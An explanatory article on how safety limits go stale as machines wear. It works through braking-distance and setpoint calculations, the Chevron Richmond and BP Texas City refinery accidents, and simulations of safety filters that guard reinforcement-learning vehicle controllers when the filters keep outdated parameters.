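# Outdated safety limits on ageing equipment run by learned controllers

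## What is a safety limit, and what does it assume about the machine?

A safety limit is a value that a machine must not cross if it is to avoid causing harm, such as a maximum pressure for a boiler, a maximum speed for a vehicle, or a minimum distance between a moving blade and a hand. Engineers usually set these limits once, before the machine enters service, using calculations, tests and the manufacturer's data. As parts wear over years of use, the limits may no longer match what the machine can safely do. This problem now also affects machines run by controllers trained on data, because a common way to keep such a controller safe is to check every action it proposes against the same limits.

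A driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse must stop before it hits anything. In this example it travels at 6 metres per second, which is fast for a warehouse but makes the arithmetic easy, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two figures in a worked example. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 36/10, or 3.6 metres. A vehicle still at full speed 3.5 metres from a person will hit that person whatever its controller does next.

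Those 3.6 metres are the vehicle's **true limit**, the boundary beyond which the machine, in its present condition, is unsafe. Nobody can observe the true limit directly, so engineers estimate it. They use the estimate to set a **safety rule**, the written or programmed limit that the machine must keep to, including the numbers in it. They also leave a **margin**, a deliberate distance between the rule and their estimate of the true limit at the time.

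The numbers in a rule can come from a design calculation, a type test or a commissioning test. A design calculation uses drawings and assumed friction. In a type test, the manufacturer measures one or a few specimens, applies the result to every unit of the model, and publishes such figures in the data sheet. Only a commissioning test measures the individual machine, installed on site, and its result describes the machine's condition only on the day of the test, usually when the machine was new.

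The operating manual of a common industrial sensor shows how such numbers end up in a rule. The German manufacturer SICK makes laser scanners that sweep a beam ahead of a vehicle and stop it when something enters a programmed zone, the protective field. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) gives the length of that field as the stopping distance plus four supplements. Worked through for the example vehicle, with an invented controller delay and an invented allowance for brake wear, the sum looks like this:

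| Part of the field length | Where the number comes from | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | Vehicle documentation | 3.60 |
| Travel during the vehicle controller's delay (0.10 s) | Vehicle documentation | 0.60 |
| Travel during the scanner's delay (0.12 s) | Scanner settings | 0.72 |
| General supplement | Fixed value | 0.10 |
| Measurement error from nearby reflectors | Fixed value | 0.20 |
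| Low ground clearance, to protect feet | Fixed value | 0.15 |
| Decreasing braking force | Vehicle documentation | 0.36 |
| **Protective field** | | **5.73** |

The last supplement matters most for an ageing machine. SICK's formula uses it to allow for weakening brakes, based on a figure that the vehicle's maker supplied in advance. In the example, 0.36 metres covers a loss of about 9 percent of the deceleration. If the brakes lose more than that, stopping uses some of the distance that engineers added to account for reflectors and feet.

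Some safety limits are wrong from the start, so an old limit may never have fitted its machine. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, reports that users sometimes give the detection zones of laser scanners the wrong dimensions, and it set up a study of how these errors arise.

### From an analytical limit to a trip point

Many limits act through a trip point, the instrument reading at which an automatic protective action starts. Nuclear engineers call this a setpoint and have worked out in the most detail how to derive it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains the reasoning in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), a guide that endorses an industry standard on the subject.

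The derivation starts at the point of harm and works back. Suppose the warehouse has a blind corner that leaves the vehicle 4 metres for braking. If it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop in that distance from at most √(2 × 5 × 4), or about 6.3 metres per second. This speed is the safety limit in the nuclear sense. If the vehicle can gain another 0.3 metres per second between the trip and the moment the motor cuts out, the trip must act by 6.0 metres per second, which is the analytical limit. According to ISA (2000), the engineering society behind the standard, the analytical limit in a power plant comes from an accident analysis, a calculation of the worst events the plant must survive.

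The speed sensor has errors of its own, so the trip point has to lie lower still:

trip point = analytical limit − total measurement uncertainty

For a quantity that is dangerous when it falls, such as a coolant level, engineers add the uncertainty to the limit instead. Under the standard, estimates of random error should hold with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence. Where the data are too sparse for such statistics, engineers must use a bounding value and document why they chose it.

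Part of the uncertainty is **sensor drift**, a slow change in the error of a sensor's readings. The NRC discusses an instrument whose vendor specifies a drift of 0.25 percent of its range per six months, but which the plant calibrates only every 24 months. If the vehicle's speed sensor had that specification and a range of 10 metres per second, its specified drift would be 0.025 metres per second per six months. Adding the drifts for the four six-month periods between calibrations gives 0.10 metres per second. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.05 metres per second, which is valid if the four drifts are independent and partly cancel.

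Suppose the sensor's other random errors amount to 0.12. If drift is random as well, the total is √(0.12² + 0.05²) = 0.13, and the trip point is 5.87 metres per second. If the sensor always drifts towards low readings, the drift adds in full, the total is 0.22, and the trip point falls to 5.78. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* (1989) warned plants that the square-root method gives too small a margin when errors are known to move in only one direction. The 2021 guide records that inadequate allowance for drift and changing conditions had caused operational problems, and that some setpoints may have let plants run outside the values in their own technical specifications.

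These precautions cover errors in the speed sensor but not wear in the brakes. If wear reduces the deceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle can stop within 4 metres only if its speed is at most √(2 × 4 × 4), or about 5.7 metres per second. Both trip points are then above the true limit, even if the speed sensor is perfect.

### Learned controllers and safety filters

A conventional controller follows equations that an engineer wrote and can analyse. A **learned controller** gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the best-known form of trial and error, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more of it. A vehicle trained this way might find faster routes than any engineer would have programmed, but its behaviour depends on the many numerical weights of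 a neural network, and nobody can inspect those weights and conclude that it will always brake in time. Hess and colleagues add that testing cannot establish this either when the machine can encounter an open-ended variety of situations, because the dangerous ones are rare.

The usual answer is to leave the controller as it is and put a **safety filter** behind it, which checks each action against the safety rule and replaces unsafe ones. Much of the literature calls this filter a shield, after *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which places it either before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner provides a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after it corrects a chosen action only if that action would break the safety rule. In both positions, the shield must account for where an action could lead later. A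 car approaching a cliff must slow down long before the edge, so the shield must exclude every state from which the fall has become unavoidable.

To look ahead, a shield needs a description of how the machine and its surroundings behave. Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shield in advance from the safety specification and a simplified model of those dynamics. The model could be inexact, but it had to be conservative, meaning it had to include everything the real system might do. Such a shield stays correct as long as the real system behaves only in ways the model includes.

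Hess and colleagues compare several kinds of filter on the braking example. The vehicle starts 8 metres from the obstacle at 6 metres per second, and its controller, a stand-in for a learned one that has missed the hazard, never brakes. A switching filter applies full braking at the last safe moment, 3.6 metres from the obstacle. A second filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the action closest to the controller's choice that still satisfies the rule. By their equations, it starts braking about 6.6 metres from the obstacle and brakes more gently. Both calculations assume that the vehicle can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared.

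The filter is attractive because it is independent of the controller. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out, it needs no information about how the controller reached its decision. Engineers can retrain or replace the controller and keep the filter. But the filter does depend on the machine, because every filter of this kind contains a description of the machine's physics.

### The rule as a formula

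Any such rule can take the form

h(x; p) ≥ 0

Here x is the state of the machine, which changes from moment to moment: its position, speed or pressure. The letter p stands for the physical parameters that the rule treats as fixed, such as brake force, mass or wall thickness. For a vehicle heading towards an obstacle, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, use

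h = distance to the obstacle − m·v² / (2F)

where v is the speed towards the obstacle, m the mass and F the greatest braking force. A vehicle of 1,000 kilograms with 5,000 newtons of braking force gives the familiar 3.6 metres for the second term.

The function h depends on the machine's state and is non-negative where that state is safe. If h also satisfies a condition on how fast it may fall, control engineers call it a **control barrier function**, and a safety filter uses it to decide which actions to allow. In the version that Stolz and colleagues use, h after the next step must be at least (1 − γ) times h now, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.1, one step may use up no more than a tenth of the reserve. The parameters affect which states count as safe, where the filter predicts an action will lead, and which actions are available to it. A filter set for 5,000 newtons can therefore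 command more braking force than a worn brake can deliver.

A **stale rule** is a safety rule whose numbers, p, no longer match the machine's present condition. In their simulation, Stolz and colleagues count the filter as consistent only if its brake force, acceleration force and mass equal those of the simulated vehicle. No real machine would pass this test for long, so what matters in practice is the direction of the difference and whether it is larger than the margin.

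If the brake force falls to 4,000 newtons, the vehicle needs 4.5 metres to stop. A switching filter with the old numbers and no margin still waits until 3.6 metres, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.7 metres per second. The outdated rule is unsafe in this case because it permits too much. If the force instead rises to 6,000 newtons after a brake replacement, the vehicle can stop in 3 metres, and the filter intervenes 0.6 metres too early every time. Nobody gets hurt, but the rule forbids too much and the operator loses work. An engineer at SICK explains in the company's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) that larger fields cause more needless stops and force vehicles to keep further apart. In simulations by Stolz and colleagues, an outdated filter led to collisions mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle heavier than the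 filter assumed.

### What can change

The strength of equipment can change. For example, a pipe's highest safe pressure is roughly proportional to the thickness of its wall. If corrosion thins the wall from 10 millimetres to 8, a limit of 40 bar should fall to about 32. The pipe looks and behaves as before until the pressure approaches the new limit.

A machine can also keep its strength but lose some of its ability to respond, as with the worn brakes. This also happens to fixed machinery behind a protective field. SICK's manual gives the required clearance as a person's approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second, multiplied by the sum of the machine's stopping time and the scanner's response time, plus a supplement for reach. A press that takes a tenth of a second longer to stop than it did at installation therefore needs another 160 millimetres of clearance.

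The change may be in the sensor that reads the state. The rule then has the right brake force and mass, but it receives the wrong x, and its allowance for sensor error is out of date. If a scanner overstates distances by half a metre, the filter brakes at 3.1 metres instead of 3.6, and the machine collides even though its brakes are as good as new.

Finally, a change in how people use the machine can invalidate a rule even without wear. When loaded to 1,250 kilograms, the example vehicle needs 4.5 metres to stop, the same distance as with the weakened brakes. The SICK engineer lists the load, the environment, the direction of travel and the state of the wheels among the things that affect braking distance, and says that the braking distance has to come from test data. The field-length formula in SICK's manual counts only the vehicle's speed, on the assumption that a person who sees the vehicle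 coming stands still. That assumption fails if the vehicle is moved to an area where people walk towards it without looking up.

### What a proof of safety covers

Researchers value safety filters because they can prove things about them, typically that a machine which starts in a safe state will stay in safe states for ever, whatever the learned controller proposes. Such a proof holds only for the p it assumes. When the brakes wear, the proof is still correct, but it no longer describes the machine. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. Hess and colleagues write that a filter in theory reduces the probability of an uncontrollable situation to zero, provided that engineers know the possible disturbances, states and actions completely and measure them accurately,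 but that in practice it can only lower that probability.

Safety can be proved for a range of parameters. If the proof covers every deceleration between 4 and 5 metres per second squared, it still holds after the vehicle loses a fifth of its braking. But the vehicle must then behave from its first day as if it needed 4.5 metres to stop, and the proof no longer holds if deceleration falls to 3.9 metres per second squared. Stolz and colleagues raise this objection to robust filters in general, because the bounds have to be tight to avoid overcautious behaviour, and tight bounds cannot cover large changes. Using a range is a sensible way to delay the problem, but somebody still has to detect when the machine leaves it.

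Good performance in daily work is weak evidence that a machine's safety limit is still valid. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, cautions that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. A vehicle may follow its route to the centimetre for months without once braking at full force, so its tracking record does not show whether it can still brake as hard as its safety limit assumes.

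Keeping p current therefore takes separate work. A **health estimate** is a measurement-based estimate of how far a component has degraded. **Recalibration** means resetting the numbers in a safety rule to match the machine's measured condition; some filters try to learn p while the machine runs. **Re-certification** is a new independent judgement that a changed machine, rule or controller is safe to operate. The **validity period** is how long people can rely on a rule before they must measure the condition again, and this estimate can be wrong. *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation* (2000), a paper from a Canadian nuclear conference, describes twelve transmitters that measured water level in steam generators for a reactor shutdown system. In August 1999, after only two years of operation, an inspector found that half of them had drifted outside the permitted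 values and some had also left the range assumed in the safety analysis, so the plant's specified calibration interval was no longer valid.

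## How does wear make a safety limit wrong?

Wear can slow a machine's response, weaken its structure or make its sensors inaccurate. Two refinery accidents that involved such faults are well documented, because investigators could take the failed parts to a laboratory. In one, which killed 15 people, the instrument that gave the operator misleading readings was working, but its calibration data were thirty years old.

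### Slower response

A light curtain or laser scanner in front of a factory press must detect a person far enough away for the press to stop in time. ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning such safeguards, gives the distance in its 2010 edition as

S = K·T + C

Here S is the minimum allowed distance between the detection point and the danger, and K is a person's approach speed, which SICK's manual sets at 1,600 millimetres per second. T is the total time from detection until the machine stops, and C allows for how far someone can reach towards the danger before the sensor responds.

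Suppose a new press stops in 0.20 seconds and C is 850 millimetres, roughly an arm's length. Then S is 1,600 × 0.20 + 850, or 1,170 millimetres. If T later rises to 0.30 seconds, S becomes 1,330 millimetres, but the scanner is still in its original position. A person who walks in with an arm outstretched can then have a hand in the press 0.1 seconds before it stops.

The time T includes a delay, while the sensor responds and a valve or relay applies the brake, and then the braking itself. A brake with constant torque M brings a rotating shaft to rest in

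t = J·ω / M

where ω is the shaft's speed and J its moment of inertia, a measure of how strongly it resists a change of speed. Suppose the delay and the braking each take 0.10 seconds in the new press. If the brake loses half its torque, braking takes twice as long and T reaches 0.30 seconds. Oil or overheating can reduce the friction of the lining. In a brake that a spring closes, a worn lining also lets the spring extend further, so it presses less hard. But T reaches 0.30 seconds just as surely if the brake is as good as new and a sticking valve applies it a tenth of a second late. The safety distance is wrong by the same 160 millimetres, and a mechanic who inspects only the linings will find nothing.

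The same loss of braking affects some rules far more than others. If the press brake loses a fifth of its torque, braking takes 0.125 seconds instead of 0.10, and the required distance grows by 40 millimetres, or about 3 percent. The same loss lengthens the warehouse vehicle's braking distance by 25 percent. The press is affected less because most of its required distance comes from arm's reach and fixed delays rather than braking. An allowance of "10 percent brake wear" therefore means little until an engineer works out its effect on the particular rule.

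### Loss of strength

Corrosion removes metal from a part. Fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, and embrittlement, a loss of toughness through heat, hydrogen or radiation, leave the metal in place but lower the load at which it breaks. In the standard theory of fracture, the stress at which a crack suddenly runs through a part is proportional to

toughness / √(crack length)

If a crack grows from 1 to 4 millimetres, the part breaks at half the stress it could bear before. If embrittlement also halves the toughness, the part breaks at a quarter of the original stress.

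A worn part may work exactly as it did when new until it fails. *A survey of models of degradation for control applications* (Zagorowska, Wu and colleagues, 2020) classifies degradation by whether it changes the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. Deposits in a heat exchanger change it, because the fluid leaves at a different temperature, but a crack growing through the exchanger's wall does not. Only specialist equipment, which is not usually part of a control system, can find the crack before it leaks. A part's strength is the load at which it would fail. Ordinary instruments measure only the load currently on the part, and normal operation does not test its strength.

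A pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, weakened in this way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported on the accident in *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). The pipe carried light gas oil, a flammable product of crude oil, at close to 340 degrees Celsius. Over the years, sulphur compounds in the oil thinned the pipe's wall by reacting with iron in the steel, a process called sulfidation corrosion.

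On 6 August 2012 the pipe began to leak. Managers kept the unit running while firefighters stripped off insulation to find the hole. The leak worsened, the pipe ruptured, and a cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees. The vapour caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 survived, and six employees suffered minor injuries, but about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Chevron's staff had considered fitting a clamp over the leak, but the Board concluded that the pipe had probably become too weak to support one.

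The ordinary readings could hardly have revealed the thinning. The wall was originally 8.2 millimetres (0.322 inches) thick. *In Cooperation with Cal/OSHA, CSB Releases Technical Report on Corrosion*, a release the U.S. Chemical Safety Board issued with California's workplace safety agency, describes a pipe sample from Chevron's El Segundo refinery. The same kind of corrosion had thinned a wall of the same original thickness there to 3.0 millimetres at its thinnest.

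If an 8-inch pipe like Richmond's lost that much metal all the way round, its inner diameter would grow by about 5 percent. At Richmond's flow of 10,800 barrels a day, the oil would slow from roughly 0.62 to 0.56 metres per second. The pumps and valves could keep the flow and pressure unchanged, so the operators would see the usual readings. But the same pressure would put about 2.7 times as much stress on the thinnest part of the wall.

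Chevron therefore depended on inspectors to measure the wall, and it used two thresholds to interpret their measurements. When a pipe reaches its alert thickness, an engineer must calculate its minimum required thickness, the least that can withstand the pressure and the structural loads, and decide whether the pipe can stay in service. The relevant values at Richmond were these:

| Wall thickness | Millimetres | Inches |
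|---|---|---|
| Original wall | 8.2 | 0.322 |
| Failed piece when inspectors measured it in 2002 | about 5.5 | about 0.21 |
| Alert thickness before the 2011 evaluation | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Default minimum in industry guidance | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| Alert thickness after the 2011 evaluation | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Minimum calculated for one small component | 0.9 | 0.036 |

In 2011, measurements indicated that the pipe would become thinner than its alert threshold of 3.6 millimetres before the next major shutdown, due in 2016. Chevron lowered the threshold to 2.5 millimetres, which it expected the pipe to stay above until after the shutdown. To justify the change, it used a structural minimum of 0.9 millimetres that an engineer had calculated for one small component, and applied it to the whole 8-inch line.

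The new alert thickness was below even the default minimum in the American Petroleum Institute's guidance. That default is for pipes below about 204 degrees, and the Board notes that the much hotter Richmond pipe probably needed a thicker wall. Even with the default, the predicted remaining life would have been under ten years, which should have started a discussion about replacement. Chevron had based the new limit on a calculation for a different component, whereas limits usually become outdated because nobody revises them.

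There had also been an earlier warning in 2002, when an inspector supervising measurements on an elbow had the contractors measure the straight pipe on either side too. The piece that later failed had already lost about a third of its wall thickness. Somebody recorded this in a note in the inspection database, but not in the part that tracks measuring points, and nobody measured the piece again.

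A simple extrapolation suggests that the 2002 reading would not have prevented the accident, even if Chevron had used it. The unit dates from 1976, and if the piece was equally old, it had lost about 2.7 millimetres in 26 years, or roughly 0.1 millimetres a year. At that rate it would still have been about 4.4 millimetres thick in 2012 and would have reached the old alert thickness only around 2020. Either the corrosion sped up after 2002, or the contractors missed the thinnest spot.

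Equipment can wear at a steady or a changing rate. Chevron's corrosion manual warned that gradual increases in temperature or sulphur content can multiply the rate of corrosion. Zagorowska and colleagues list degradation that is linear, levels off or accelerates exponentially. One measurement isn't enough to tell which pattern a part is following, so it is most useful as a reason to measure the same part again.

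### Wrong readings

Sensors drift because deposits build up on a probe, a diaphragm slowly deforms or electronic components age. Even if the sensor has not changed, a change in the process around it can make the reading wrong, because the factor that converts the raw signal into a reading may no longer apply. Fitting a new sensor but keeping the old conversion factor corrects only the drift.

Instruments for liquid level are a good example, because many of them measure something else. Digital Refining's *Fundamentals of refinery safety* describes a type that measures the difference in pressure between two heights and converts it as follows:

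level in inches = 28 × pressure difference in pounds per square inch / specific gravity

Specific gravity is the density of a liquid relative to water. A pressure difference of one pound per square inch corresponds to 35 inches of liquid with a specific gravity of 0.8, but 51 inches at a specific gravity of 0.55. An instrument set for the heavier liquid therefore shows 69 percent of the lighter liquid's true level.

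A different type of level instrument, with the same dependence on density, played a central part in the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators restarting a distillation tower pumped in liquid hydrocarbons while misunderstandings among staff delayed the flow out to storage. The tower overfilled and its relief valves opened. Liquid ran into a disposal drum and out of a stack into the open air, forming a flammable cloud that an idling vehicle probably ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people, all in or near trailers beside the unit, and injured 180.

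Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the control room display showed the liquid level at 78 percent of the instrument's range, about 2.4 metres, when the true level was 48 metres. Over the previous three hours, the displayed level had fallen from 97 to 78 percent while the true level rose. The operator believed the display because he expected the level to fall as the tower heated up.

The instrument contained a displacer, a solid body hanging in the liquid. The displacer's apparent weight falls as the liquid covers more of it, and the instrument converts this loss into a level. Once the liquid covers the whole displacer, a further rise doesn't change the reading, which then depends only on the liquid's density. After the accident, the Board had a workshop test the instrument in three liquids. The results implied that a fully covered displacer would read 100 percent at a specific gravity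 of 0.705. The hot liquid at the base of the tower had a specific gravity of about 0.55, which gives a reading of 78 percent (0.55 / 0.705), the same as the operator saw. The reading fell as the liquid warmed because the liquid became less dense.

An alarm set at 80 percent on that instrument could not have sounded while the liquid was that hot, even with the tower full to the top. The instrument's actual alarm, set at 72 percent, had been active throughout, but it was useless because operators routinely filled the tower beyond the instrument's range during a startup and so expected the alarm.

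The instrument's calibration was out of date because it was based on old data. The Board found that the instrument was set for a specific gravity of 0.8, but the liquid's specific gravity was only 0.67 even at ambient temperature. Nobody had updated the instrument's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was used in a different process with a different feed. Technicians said they could not have used a corrected sheet anyway, because the sheets were in an engineer's office and did not normally come with their work orders. Investigators found no record of any work on the instrument in the five years before the accident.

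Wear did contribute through a second device, a high-level switch on the tower that was wired independently of the level instrument and set at about the same 2.4 metres. It should have sounded during the night, hours before the explosion, but its internal parts were worn, misaligned and sticking. Staff had reported it faulty several times in two years, and maintenance workers said colleagues had closed work orders without completing the repairs. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. He could not check by eye either, because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. Technicians also needed the glass to calibrate the level instrument properly.

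These faults also undermined an earlier safety review of the relief system, which had treated overfilling the tower as too unlikely to consider, citing the level instrument and its alarm. Yet BP did not list either as critical equipment, which would have called for regular tests. BP had also not set a safe operating limit for a high level in the tower.

### Limits that depend on one another

BP did revise one of the Texas City tower's limits for wear. In 2003, because of corrosion, it lowered the tower's maximum allowable working pressure from 4.8 to 2.8 bar above atmospheric pressure and lowered the opening pressures of the three relief valves to match. This was the right kind of correction for the tower's wall.

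But a relief valve passes less vapour at a lower pressure. According to calculations the Board commissioned, the valves and their discharge pipe could carry about 143 tonnes of vapour an hour at the old pressure and only 97 at the new one. A complete loss of cooling at full production would have required them to carry about 238. BP neither enlarged the valves nor reduced the unit's production capacity. The discharge pipe had already been too narrow at the old pressure, so the correction worsened an existing fault.

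This did not cause the explosion, in which the tower filled with liquid for other reasons, but it shows that recalibrating one number may not be enough, because a single worn part can affect several. The thinner wall made the pressure limit outdated, and the new pressure limit then made the valve sizes and the permitted production rate outdated too. The warehouse vehicle has a similar problem. If its owner enters a weaker brake force in the safety filter but leaves the scanner's protective field at its old length, the filter accounts for the wear but the field is still set for a new vehicle.

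### Why identical machines age differently

Chevron could reasonably believe that its Richmond pipe would last until 2016, because most of its thickness data came from places where the metal was corroding slowly. Inspectors usually measure pipes at elbows and other fittings, where turbulent flow tends to remove metal fastest. This works well for most kinds of damage, since a whole pipe circuit loses metal at a similar rate, so a few measurements can represent all of it.

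Sulfidation corrosion is an exception. Steel with less than 0.10 percent silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more, and manufacturers generally make fittings from steel with relatively high silicon. The Board found 0.16 percent silicon in the elbow next to the rupture and 0.01 percent in the piece that failed. Chevron had 19 measuring points on the 8-inch line, including one on that elbow, but none on the failed piece.

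In an example with invented rates, an elbow with a wall 8.2 millimetres thick that loses 0.01 millimetres a year still has 7.8 millimetres after 36 years, while a piece beside it that corrodes 16 times as fast has 2.4. Both carry the same oil at the same temperature, and both can meet the specification that Chevron's line followed, because it set no minimum for silicon. Half of the 12 samples that investigators took from the 8-inch line and an adjoining 12-inch line contained less than 0.10 percent silicon. Pipe makers have generally kept silicon above that level since the mid-1980s, but more than 95 percent of the 144 refineries in the United States were built before then.

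Chevron's metallurgists knew about the problem and in 2009 recommended that inspectors measure every component of hot carbon-steel lines like this one. The refinery's planners turned down proposals to inspect or replace the section that later failed, because existing data indicated that it would last until 2016. Those data came from slow-corroding fittings, and the rejected inspection was designed to find out whether other parts were corroding faster. Refiners can also use steel with 9 percent chromium, which corrodes about nine times more slowly than carbon steel under these conditions, without the large differences from piece to piece.

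The same difficulty arises with a fleet of machines. Suppose a manufacturer allows for a 9 percent loss of braking on every warehouse vehicle, as in the earlier protective-field example. After some years, the average loss across 100 vehicles is 6 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Although the allowance exceeds the average loss, about 16 of the vehicles have lost more than 9 percent if the losses follow a normal distribution. Raising the allowance to 11 percent would still leave about five vehicles uncovered, and would make all the others keep a longer distance than they need.

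Even this calculation assumes that all the vehicles belong to one population. If a supplier delivered a batch of softer brake linings for ten of them, the fleet average would barely change, just as the readings from Richmond's elbows did not represent the low-silicon pipe. A larger margin covers ordinary scatter but protects poorly against a group of machines that wear differently. For those, an owner has to measure the individual unit or know which batch its parts came from.

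Machines can also differ from the day they start work. Zagorowska and colleagues mention faults from manufacture, storage and installation, and they add that maintenance may restore only part of the original performance. Some systems improve during an initial running-in period. After that, temperature, humidity and how people operate the equipment affect how quickly each unit degrades. A vehicle that brakes hard at the bottom of a ramp all day will need new brake linings sooner than an identical one on a level floor.

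The controller can be one of these influences. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020) simulated a small electric motor whose shaft wore faster the faster it turned. At constant full voltage, the wear reached the failure value after about 3.4 seconds of simulated time. They then trained a controller by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the shaft last 9 seconds, and it came close. The time scale is artificial, but the same simulated motor lasted more than two and a half times as long because the controller drove it differently.

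The experiment also depended on knowing the wear rate exactly. If the controller ran a real shaft at a steady speed and the shaft wore 20 percent faster than the model assumed, it would fail after about 7.5 seconds instead of 9. Jha and colleagues recognise that units in a large fleet can vary widely, and point to degradation models that adjust to measurements from each unit.

Their simulation concerned the life of a part and did not test a safety limit. In both refinery accidents, people rather than learned controllers made the operating decisions. The collisions that Stolz and colleagues reported under outdated filters were also simulated. But a safety filter at Texas City would have received the same 78 percent reading as the operator, and a rule that allowed the tower to fill to 80 percent would have let the pumping continue.

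## What happens to a learned controller when its safety filter is out of date?

Stolz and colleagues simulated a vehicle run by a learned controller, then changed its brakes, engine and mass while the safety filter kept the old values. They next corrected the filter and then retrained the controller, which separates the effects of the two repairs.

### A vehicle among ten obstacles

The simulated vehicle drives on a flat surface towards a goal, past ten round obstacles whose positions and sizes change randomly between runs. At each step the controller chooses a forward or backward force and a turning rate. A run ends when the vehicle reaches the goal or hits an obstacle, or after 150 steps.

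The controller is a neural network. Stolz and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that changes the network a little at a time. The controller gained 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for a collision, and otherwise gained points for progress and lost some for accelerating and for taking time. The researchers tried 100 combinations of training settings, kept the best five, and used each to train one controller, or policy, for two million steps. The safety filter was active throughout training and used the correct numbers for the vehicle.

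The filter requires the vehicle's distance from every obstacle to exceed its braking distance, m·v²/(2F), where m is its mass, v is its speed and F is its greatest braking force. In the simulation's own units, the original vehicle has a mass of 1 and a greatest braking force of 2, so it needs a distance of 1 to stop from a speed of 2. If the braking force falls to 1, the vehicle needs a distance of 2, but a filter that still uses the old force lets it approach to within 1 at that speed. Full braking from there removes only half of the vehicle's kinetic energy before it hits the obstacle at a speed of about 1.4.

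The same calculation for other values that the researchers tried gives the following, always for a speed of 2 and for brakes applied fully at the old distance of 1:

| Braking force | Mass | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Hits at speed 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Hits at speed 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Hits at speed 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Just stops |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Stops with 0.4 to spare |
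| 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Hits at speed 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Stops with 0.6 to spare |

Small losses do more harm here than one might expect. If the vehicle keeps a share r of its original deceleration and starts braking at the old distance, then

impact speed = original speed × √(1 − r)

If the rule has no margin, a vehicle that has lost 10 percent of its braking still has 32 percent of its initial speed at impact. The warehouse vehicle, travelling at 6 metres per second, would collide at 1.9 metres per second.

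The filter in the experiment acts less abruptly than this. It lets its reserve h shrink by at most a set fraction per step, so it slows the vehicle gradually, and weaker brakes make no difference until the filter commands more force than they can deliver. It can also turn the vehicle aside, because only the speed towards the obstacle counts. Some vehicles with weakened brakes will therefore still miss the obstacles.

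### Four states of repair

Stolz and colleagues varied the greatest braking force and the greatest accelerating force from 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5, and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 in steps of 0.2. For each setting they ran all five policies for 100 episodes each under four conditions:

| Condition | Safety filter | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old numbers | Original |
| 2 | New numbers | Original |
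| 3 | New numbers | Fine-tuned for another 200,000 steps, at half the learning rate |
| 4 | New numbers | Retrained from scratch for 2 million steps |

When the filter used the old numbers, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses. They disappeared across the whole range of settings once the filter had the new numbers, although the controller had not changed.

When the brakes were weak, the updated filter made the vehicle safer but less likely to reach its goal, because it required longer braking distances and intervened more often. With brakes stronger than the original ones, the vehicle reached its goal more often because the updated filter no longer kept it needlessly far from obstacles.

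Retraining the controller had only a minor effect, except when the vehicle had a stronger engine than before. The stronger engine had slightly reduced performance when only the filter was updated, and both fine-tuning and full retraining then improved the reward and the share of runs that reached the goal. Stolz and colleagues attribute the minor effect in other settings partly to the simplicity of the vehicle. They expect larger effects in complex systems and for controllers that work closer to their performance limits.

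The simulation has no noise, and the corrected filter had exactly the right force and mass. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that a properly built filter will prevent every collision, so the disappearance of the collisions confirms that the researchers built theirs properly. They could not have predicted from the theory that a policy trained for one vehicle would still work tolerably well in another once the filter was right. For an owner with limited time, this suggests correcting the filter first and retraining the controller only if the machine then does its job badly. A retrained controller may also need fresh approval.

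Both repairs took place between runs. An update during a run can come too late. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at a speed of 2, at a distance of 1.5 from an obstacle, when the braking force in the filter is corrected from 2 to 1. The old value implied that the vehicle could stop with 0.5 to spare, but it actually needs 0.5 more than the distance it has. Unless it can steer clear, it will crash even though the filter is now accurate. The filter has to be updated while the vehicle is still slow enough or far enough away to stop in time.

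### How the framework passes a change to the filter

The experiment tested a way of keeping a filter's numbers consistent with engineers' other descriptions of a machine. A company may describe one vehicle in a mechanical drawing, a brake model, a load specification and a simulator. The filter takes its brake force and mass from such descriptions, but usually somebody copies the values in once, and a later change to the brake model doesn't reach the filter. Stolz and colleagues treat the filter and the learned controller as models too, and link them with the others in what software engineers call a virtual single underlying model.

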